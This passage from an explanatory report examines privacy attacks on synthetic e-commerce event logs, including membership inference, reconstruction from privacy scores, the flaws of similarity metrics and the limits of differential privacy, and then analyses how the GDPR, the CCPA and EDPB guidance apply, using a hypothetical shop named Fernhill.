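A successful attack is evidence that a synthetic log can expose people, but these attacks don't cover every way that could happen. Membership inference, for example, doesn't test whether someone could match a synthetic session directly to another company's records.

Attribute inference has to be measured against a baseline. If many people who buy kettles also buy descalers, an attacker can use the synthetic log to make a good guess about a kettle buyer who was never in Fernhill's data. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore count as a leak only what an attacker learns because the person's own record was included. If an attacker correctly predicts a customer's bath rail purchase 10% of the time when the generator wasn't trained on her history and 60% of the time when it was, the leak about her is 50 percentage points.

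Reconstruction is usually the most serious attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, points out that membership inference assumes the attacker already knows what the record contains.

### Unusual people are the most exposed

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They trained three kinds of generator, all without differential privacy, on samples of 1,000 records from Texas hospital records and US census data. For each dataset, they directed their attacks at five randomly chosen people and five with rare or extreme values, such as very high hospital charges.

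The attacker had 10,000 similar records and knew how the generator was trained. As in the shadow-model attack on recommenders, the attacker trained imitations of the generator, some with the target person's record and some without, so that a classifier could learn to tell their outputs apart.

Stadler and colleagues scored each person's protection from 0 (the synthetic data protected them no better than publishing the real data) to 1 (the attacker gained nothing). The randomly chosen people scored close to 1. In one attack on the hospital data, four of the five unusual patients averaged below 0.8 across all three generators. One patient scored almost 0 with CTGAN.

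Which people were exposed depended on the generator and on the features the attacker examined, so a company could not have predicted who would be at risk. Synthetic data did better in some attribute inference tests. It almost perfectly hid how long all five unusual patients stayed in hospital, while a conventional method of removing and blurring details gave three of them little protection.

These datasets were small and had few targets. One ordinary customer should have less influence on a generator trained on a million people's records, but a log of any size can contain a search phrase that only one person typed.

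### Why similarity tests mislead

Testing a generator with attacks can be very expensive. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 generators to train the attack and another 1,000 to evaluate it for each person they targeted in their main experiments. If one training run cost Fernhill €2,000, as in the earlier retraining example, checking one customer this way would cost €4 million.

Many companies use a test that takes less work, measuring how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve vendors of synthetic data. Five didn't offer differential privacy and relied on such tests to support their privacy claims.

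To run the tests, a company sets aside some real records that the generator never sees, then checks whether the synthetic records are closer to the training records than the held-out records are. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) argues for a version of this comparison. If synthetic records are about as likely to resemble a held-out person as a person in the training data, the resemblance doesn't reveal who was in that data.

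The weakness is that these tests summarise the whole dataset. Suppose Fernhill makes 1,000 synthetic sessions and compares them with 1,000 held-out ones. It measures each session's distance as the number of events it would have to change to match the nearest training session. One common test uses the fifth percentile of these distances, which here is the 50th-smallest.

| Test | Held-out sessions | Synthetic sessions | Result |
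|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a training session | 30 | 21 | Pass |
| 50th-smallest distance | 1 change | 2 changes | Pass |

Twenty of the 21 synthetic copies are harmless, such as a visit in which someone opens the bestselling kettle's page and leaves. The other is a copy of the session about the hip operation. That copy doesn't change either test's result, because the exact-copy test allows up to 30 copies and the distance test doesn't depend on the values of distances below the 50th-smallest. Event logs may be especially prone to this problem because they contain many short, identical visits.

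Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. They generated more than 10,000 datasets using nine combinations of generator and data, and in seven of those combinations every dataset passed the tests. In one of the seven, they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another combination, where 12% of datasets failed the tests, the attacks worked just as well on the datasets that passed.

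They also tested two newer diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. All 20 datasets passed the distance test. On most of them, an attacker who saw only the models' output could still identify more than 5% of the training records he tested, without mistaking any of the 200 records from outside the training data for training records.

Similarity tests can also exaggerate the danger. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that copying a record doesn't identify anyone if, say, 250 people in the population share the same details. This applies to the 20 harmless visits above. A useful test would have to account for how rare a copied session is among all the people who might have produced it.

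Deleting exact copies from the synthetic log doesn't solve the problem either. If the generator would normally produce a session dozens of times but the published log never contains it, an attacker can infer that Fernhill removed it because it matched a real customer's session.

### Rebuilding records from privacy scores

The scores from these tests can leak information if users of the generator can see them. Suppose Fernhill gives a contractor access to its generator and a screen showing how many sessions in a synthetic log are exact copies of real ones. The contractor adds one invented session to the log and checks again. If the count rises by one, a real session in the training data matches the invented one. If he knows all but one of the products in a customer's session, he can try each of Fernhill's 10,000 products as the missing one until the count rises.

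In their 2023 study, Ganev and De Cristofaro used this kind of comparison to infer membership and missing attributes with 100% success. They also built a more ambitious attack, ReconSyn, which doesn't require part of a record in advance. It first uses the scores to collect synthetic records that are copies of real ones. It then alters other records and uses the scores to search for more matches.

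Across five generators and five datasets, ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records, with no false positives. Training the generator with differential privacy didn't stop the attack, because the company calculated the scores from the real data without adding noise.

The attack requires repeated access to the generator and its exact scores, so it would not work against a shop that published one synthetic log and kept the scores private. But vendors have a reason to show the scores, because clients want evidence that the data are private.

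### Attacks on sequences

Location histories resemble event logs more closely than census tables do, because they record a series of timed events for each person. Bouras and colleagues attacked four generators of such histories, with full access to each model. Their attack on MoveSim detected membership in the training data with an AUC of 0.70, while the attacks on the other three scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. The researchers ran only one simple attack on each model, so a stronger attack might find more leakage.

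Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, studied generators that alter real journeys one at a time. They measured the distance between a person's real journey and the nearest released one. If that distance was below a threshold, they concluded that the person's journey was among the originals.

One of their targets was LSTM-TrajGAN, which they tested on a set of New York check-ins by 193 people:

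| What the attacker had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Similar real journeys and the target's full journey | 98.5% |
| The released journeys and the target's full journey | 98.5% |
| Similar real journeys and a quarter of the target's visits | 82% to 84% |

Bouras and colleagues had attacked the same model, trained on the same kind of check-ins, and done no better than guessing. They tried to tell whether a journey had been used to train the model, whereas Cherigui and colleagues tried to tell whether the model had altered that journey to produce the released data. A company could therefore pass the first kind of test and still expose the people whose records it altered.

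Journeys altered by LSTM-TrajGAN can still be matched to the users who made them. When Cherigui and colleagues trained a user-matching program on altered journeys, it reached 76% accuracy. The original LSTM-TrajGAN paper had argued that the method protected privacy because the program's accuracy fell from 94% on real journeys to 46% on altered ones, but in that test the program had learned only from real journeys.

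SimTrace also makes each synthetic session from one real session. Its hashed records and invented products would make this kind of attack harder, but it favours sessions that add new products, so it may draw disproportionately on unusual shoppers.

Its persona text could also expose someone. One example published by Lu and colleagues describes a shopper who viewed two products, with an average time of 347.5 seconds. Somebody with access to the shop's raw log could search it for a session with those values. An outsider would need another record of the same visit. Their main evaluation covers realism and usefulness, not resistance to attacks.

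Some research on other kinds of sequences is more reassuring. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy. But medical measurements don't contain search phrases or product codes, so the conclusion may not apply to shopping data.

Published attacks on synthetic shopping logs are hard to find, so nobody can say how often an attacker could recognise a customer from the pauses between her clicks or by combining several synthetic sessions. It is also unclear how much safer a log becomes as the number of customers grows.

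### What differential privacy guarantees, and where it falls short

Differential privacy limits the risk to even the most unusual customer, and that limit holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. With a small epsilon, even an exact copy of someone's session proves little, because the generator would have been almost as likely to produce it without their data.

Researchers and regulators haven't agreed on a safe epsilon. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, although the formal guarantee is already very weak at 10. An epsilon of 10 may still help in practice. Against one attack, Stadler and colleagues measured a protection score for an unusual hospital patient of 0.77 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.97 at 1. A different attack might do better, so these scores are not guarantees.

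Standard software for differentially private training also protects individual training examples, so if each example is a session, the stated epsilon covers one session rather than all of a customer's sessions.

The noise also costs accuracy. Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's risk of death in five categories:

| Training data, from 1,000 patients | Accuracy on real patients |
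|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% |
| Records with details removed or blurred | 70.5% |
| Synthetic, without differential privacy | 68.0% |
| Synthetic, epsilon 10 | 62.0% |

With 5,000 patients, the private synthetic data reached 68.4%, compared with 68.9% for the non-private version. Much of the extra loss therefore disappeared as the dataset grew.

As in the recommender tests, a private log usually loses the most accuracy for small groups. If only 200 Fernhill customers use screen readers, the log may not show how they move through the shop. Fernhill could then use the log to redesign a page and make that page worse for them without noticing.

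Software mistakes can void the guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two private generators at an epsilon of 0.1, which should have kept every protection score above 0.89, but two of the five unusual hospital patients scored below 0.1. The programs had read the possible values and numeric ranges directly from the real data without adding noise, so a rare value could reveal that a particular person was in the data. After the researchers corrected this, most scores were within the guarantee.

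Fernhill could avoid that mistake for products by using its public catalogue as the list. It has no equivalent list of search phrases, and making one from customers' searches would repeat the mistake. Bouras and colleagues note that some generators of location data also had faulty proofs of differential privacy.

### How much would a real intruder know?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has been much more optimistic about synthetic data. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote it as arguing that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible" because it reduces the original data to a limited set of parameters, after which the individual observations no longer exist.

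That reasonably describes a simulator with a few settings, such as the share of visits that end in a purchase, but it isn't true of a transition table that keeps one customer's rare steps or a neural model that preserves a value like "Holland-Netherlands".

A better objection to the attack studies is that they assume an unusually well-informed attacker. In Stadler and colleagues' membership test, the attacker knew the target's complete record and the training method, and had thousands of similar records. Some tests of differential privacy go further, giving the attacker full access to a model trained on only two or three records. Ganev and De Cristofaro accept that such assumptions may be too strong for real situations and that differential privacy may therefore overstate the practical risk.

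The UK's data protection regulator uses a less extreme standard, the "motivated intruder", who is competent and has suitable resources. For Fernhill, this could be a data broker that already holds some customers' purchase histories and can afford to train its own generators. A customer's former partner would have far less technical skill, but might recognise a search phrase about the customer's operation by reading the log.

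Some attacks also need less information than critics suggest. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (2023) describes one that needs only the published data and a general idea of what normal data look like. The attacker looks for places where synthetic records are more concentrated than expected. If bath rails and book stands appear together far more often in Fernhill's synthetic log than in another shop's sales, the attacker may suspect that the generator copied a real customer. Cherigui and colleagues' attack worked about as well with only the released journeys as with additional real ones, although the attacker still needed to know at least part of the target's journey.

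As with recommenders, an intruder who learns only that someone is a Fernhill customer learns little about her. Finding out what she bought requires attribute inference or reconstruction, and the strongest results here for those attacks depend on access to privacy scores. Fernhill can prevent attacks that rely on these scores by keeping them private. Removing search phrases and very rare products before training would make it harder for the former partner to recognise her, but a data broker might still identify her from an unusual combination of ordinary purchases.

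## Does using synthetic event logs take a developer outside the law?

Using a synthetic log can take only part of a project outside privacy law. To make one, Fernhill must collect real events and train a generator on them, and both steps use personal data. The synthetic log itself can fall outside the GDPR if it is anonymous, and outside the CCPA if it is deidentified. Even then, both laws apply again when Fernhill runs the purchase model on a customer's current session.

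### Collecting the log and training the generator

Fernhill must follow the same rules when it collects the real log, even if it plans to replace the log with synthetic data later. It still needs consent in Europe for a script that reports scrolling, and it must still give customers notice in both Europe and California.

Training the generator is a further use of the log. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the original processing also covers anonymisation if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. If Fernhill has told customers from the start that it records page requests to improve its recommendations, and relies on legitimate interest, that basis could also cover a generator built for those recommendations. If it collected the events only to process orders, it would have to show that the new purpose is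 compatible with the old one, as it would before training the purchase model directly on the log.

The ban on processing sensitive data applies at this stage too. Fernhill needs an exception before it feeds the generator an order for a menorah or a search about a hip operation, even if nothing similar appears in the synthetic log. Filtering the log afterwards doesn't remove that requirement, because Fernhill has already processed the sensitive data by then.

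The EDPB expects a company to tell people clearly that it will use their personal data to produce anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover. The company should not call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, and it should keep records of how it tested the result.

In California, Fernhill can usually train a generator without consent if it has disclosed the purpose and customers would expect it. In-house training isn't a sale, so the right to opt out of sales may not cover it. In the earlier example, Fernhill had to remove the 40,000 customers who had opted out from a coded log before selling it. It could instead train a generator on all 400,000 Californian customers and sell the synthetic log, and if that log is deidentified, the opt-outs don't apply to it. Fernhill would still have to show that building a product for sale fits what its customers expected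 when they browsed the shop, which is harder than justifying better recommendations.

### When the output escapes the GDPR

The EDPB's draft suggests testing whether an inference comes from one person's data with the comparison described earlier for attribute inference. The company produces the output with and without her records. If an observer can draw the inference only from the output made with her records, the output relates to her.

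Both versions of Fernhill's synthetic log would probably show that kettle buyers often buy descalers. Fernhill can apply that pattern to a new customer without making the log personal data, but the conclusion Fernhill draws about her is personal data.

Anonymity has to hold for everyone in the original log. If someone could identify a single customer from a synthetic session, the EDPB would treat the whole log as containing personal data unless Fernhill handled that session separately. But a lucky guess isn't enough. The EDPB gives the example of an observer who infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, but gets only one right and can't tell which. It doesn't consider this technique effective enough to count. By the same reasoning, a synthetic session that happens to copy a real one may be harmless if nobody can tell whose it is.

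Differential privacy suits this test because it limits the difference between the two versions. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that synthetic data are not sufficiently anonymous without it, but that differential privacy, properly applied, can make both the generator and its output anonymous. This is persuasive when epsilon is small, but neither they nor the EDPB gives a value at which a log becomes anonymous, so it is unclear whether a regulator would consider the remaining risk insignificant even at an epsilon of 1.

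Legal scholars also disagree. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, some think synthetic data can be personal, pseudonymous or anonymous, depending on how easily people can be identified from it, while others think the law should treat synthetic data as anonymous.

### Who holds the log matters

Fernhill could compare a synthetic session with its real log and perhaps find the customer behind it. A university laboratory that receives only the synthetic log may have no realistic way to identify that customer. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the synthetic log could then be anonymous for the laboratory but not for Fernhill.

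Fernhill's synthetic log might also not be anonymous if Fernhill protected its real log badly. The EDPB describes a similar case, in which a media company shares supposedly anonymous data but keeps the information needed to reverse the anonymisation on poorly protected servers. Hackers could plausibly obtain both, so the shared data are not anonymous from their perspective.

A company that can't predict who will receive its data can use the EDPB's simplified approach. The company ignores differences in what various people know or can do, and tests whether anyone could identify a customer. If no one could, it can safely treat the data as anonymous. Data that fail the test may still be anonymous for a particular recipient. This approach makes sense for a log that Fernhill plans to publish. The EDPB recommends repeating such assessments periodically, and expects AI agents to make re-identification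 easier.

### What California leaves open

The CCPA's definitions of personal, aggregate and deidentified information don't mention synthetic data. The California agency's examples of privacy-enhancing technologies for risk assessments include differential privacy and federated learning, but not synthetic data.

It is therefore unclear whether an invented session is deidentified information or isn't information about a consumer. Only deidentified information requires the public promise and the contracts described earlier. A session generated from handwritten rules probably needs neither. This is less certain if the generator was trained on real customers, because someone might reasonably link its output to one of them. Fernhill can mostly avoid the dispute by making the promise and signing the contracts.

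Fernhill should consider the generator separately from the log. Under AB 1008, an AI system that can output personal information may contain personal information, so the generator may contain it even if Fernhill has removed every risky session from the log it releases.

### SimTrace, step by step

SimTrace, a system from Lu and colleagues, has an AI agent re-enact real sessions. For shops without their own logging, it connects to two analytics tools, Microsoft Clarity and PostHog. Both rely on scripts in the page, so if Fernhill used either, it would need its European customers' consent before recording their sessions.

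Even after SimTrace has hashed the identifiers, the log is only pseudonymised for Fernhill, because Fernhill holds the key and the order table. Lu and colleagues call the hashed log anonymised.

The agent then receives each shopper's sequence of actions and the inferred intent and persona, which are also personal data as long as Fernhill can link them to a customer. Lu and colleagues generated their dataset with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A shop that used an outside company's model this way would be sending that company coded customer histories, and would need a contract limiting what the company could do with them.

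The output is the hardest part to classify. Each synthetic session follows one real session, and Lu and colleagues used matched pairs of the two in their purchase test. Anyone with the list of pairs and the real log could trace a synthetic session to the original. The published example session also includes a user code and a session code, but Lu and colleagues don't explain whether these match codes in the real log.

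Even if Fernhill destroyed the list and changed the codes, it might still match a synthetic session to the original by comparing their sequences of actions, since the method is designed to keep them similar. The synthetic log would therefore probably remain personal data for Fernhill while it kept the real log. Destroying the list would also make it harder to find the right synthetic session if a customer asked Fernhill to erase their data.

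An outsider would find this much harder, because the product names are invented and he has no real log to compare with the synthetic one. The output might be anonymous for him, but Lu and colleagues report no privacy test in the paper or its appendices. A shop that wanted to release such a log would have to run its own test.

### Synthetic data from an unlawful log

Suppose Fernhill trained its generator on the scrolling records of customers who had clicked "reject". If the synthetic log is anonymous, the EDPB's reasoning about anonymous models, described earlier, should apply to it too, so Fernhill could use the log. But a regulator could still act against the collection and training, and might order Fernhill to erase the generator.

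Ganev and De Cristofaro cite research by Whitney and Norman on how companies could use synthetic data to get around consent and obscure where data came from. This could make enforcement harder for the US Federal Trade Commission, which relies on a lack of consent when it seeks the deletion of models. The Avast order covered products derived from browsing records, but investigators can enforce such an order only if they can trace which products came from those records.

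### What regulators say

Regulators broadly agree that synthetic data are useful but not automatically anonymous. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) notes in its guidance *Synthetic data* that generating them requires real data and may involve processing personal information. Whether the synthetic data are anonymous depends on whether someone can infer the original personal information from them. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also considers creating synthetic data from real personal data to be processing under the GDPR.

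The EDPS sees a possible privacy benefit in synthetic data, but only "upon a privacy assurance assessment". The assessment should examine how far people can be identified in the data and what an observer would learn about them. The law firm Timelex also considers a thorough assessment essential.

Singapore's data protection commission published a more procedural guide in July 2024. Under the guide, a company understands and prepares its real data, generates the synthetic data, assesses the risk of re-identification and manages whatever risk remains. The guide is practical advice under a different law, so following it doesn't establish that a log is anonymous under European law.

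The ICO is the most explicit that protection can vary with the setting. It accepts that a company may add less noise to data in a secure research environment than to data it publishes. It also warns that some projects can't achieve an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness. Its example is fraud detection, which may depend on the unusual records that privacy measures suppress. The EDPB's draft also takes the setting into account, but recommends a safety margin in case attackers become more capable.

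Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the EDPB's approach as cautious but more structured than the 2014 opinion it updates. A company that assessed a dataset under the old opinion before the new guidelines came out doesn't have to start again.

### Synthetic data and the correction of bias

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to consider synthetic data before using sensitive personal data. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. Providers that use sensitive data must also restrict access to it, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why they needed it.

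The Commission's companion bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would move this rule to a new Article 4a. According to CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report supported by Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among others, the new article would cover all AI systems and wouldn't be limited to their providers. The bill was still under negotiation when the report came out in June, so a developer should check which article is in force before relying on either.

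A model that assesses the creditworthiness of Fernhill's customers for instalment plans is likely to be high-risk, but a purchase model isn't. Only the wider rule would therefore help Fernhill use sensitive data to correct bias in its recommendations.

Synthetic data may be a poor substitute here because they can hide the problem. Suppose Fernhill's model puts the right product in its first ten suggestions 30% of the time overall, but only 18% of the time for customers who use screen readers. If a test on synthetic sessions gives 27% for that group, it hides most of the gap. Fernhill can discover this only by checking real sessions, so requiring it to prove that synthetic data fail before it may look at any real ones would be circular. A limited test on a small real sample seems a reasonable compromise, but the rule doesn't expressly provide for one.

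### Does good synthetic data make the real log unnecessary?

A company that relies on legitimate interest must show that it needs personal data. Suppose Fernhill's model finds the right product 30% of the time whether Fernhill trains it on real or synthetic sessions. A regulator could then argue that training on the real sessions is unnecessary.

The EDPB's draft on web scraping suggests considering synthetic data before collecting personal data, and replacing some or all of the real data with it afterwards where feasible. The draft doesn't cover data an organisation already holds about its own customers, so it applies to Fernhill only by analogy.

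Fernhill could reply that it needs the real log to make the synthetic one. If it wants a single purchase model, it can train directly on three months of European events, about 54 million. Training a generator on the same events uses data from just as many customers and leaves Fernhill with a generator and a second log that could both leak, so the synthetic route isn't clearly less intrusive.

The reply is weaker if Fernhill has several projects. Instead of five teams each keeping a copy of the log, one small team could train a generator and then delete its copy. Fernhill might also need fewer people's data. If a generator trained on data from 60,000 European customers were good enough, the other 540,000 customers' data could stay out of the training. The ICO notes that synthesis can turn a small dataset into a large one, and that this can support data minimisation when it replaces further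 collection. But the SimTrace tests didn't measure whether a small log can replace a large one.

A simulator that uses no customer data would be the strongest challenge to Fernhill's claim. Under the EDPB's standard, it would have to work "just as effectively", and a log based on Fernhill's own assumptions probably wouldn't.

The SimTrace comparisons were too small to show whether Fernhill needs the real log. Since a company has to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, Fernhill should run its own comparison before claiming that it needs the log. It should also use synthetic sessions for tasks where realism hardly matters, such as testing its database.

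Synthetic data may help Fernhill more in the balancing test. The EDPB counts it in a company's favour if the company immediately anonymises data and deletes the originals. Fernhill would get little credit for making a synthetic log while keeping every real session for later.

### Which duties remain

The table assumes that Fernhill collects events on its own site and trains in-house. "Source duties" are the duties that apply to the real log. In Europe, they include consent for events that scripts record, a legal basis, notice, minimisation, and responding to objections and erasure requests. In California, they include notice, a purpose that fits customers' expectations, and responding to deletion requests.

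| Training data | GDPR and cookie rule | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Source duties throughout | Source duties throughout, plus opt-outs if Fernhill sells or shares the log |
| Pseudonymised log | Source duties throughout, though the codes count as a safeguard | Same as the raw log, unless the coded log meets the full test for deidentified information |
| Aggregated totals | Source duties until Fernhill has made the totals, then none if they are anonymous | Source duties for the log, none for true aggregates |
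| Synthetic log without differential privacy | Source duties for the log and generator training. Fernhill should treat the output as personal data unless testing supports anonymity | Source duties for the log and generator training. The output is exempt if deidentified, which requires Fernhill's promises and contracts |
| Synthetic log with differential privacy | The same source duties, but a stronger case that the output is anonymous | The same source duties, but a stronger case that the output is deidentified. The promises and contracts are still advisable |
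| Simulated log made without real records | No source duties. If the simulator uses another company's AI model, Fernhill should check whether that model contains personal data | No source duties, with the same check on another company's model |
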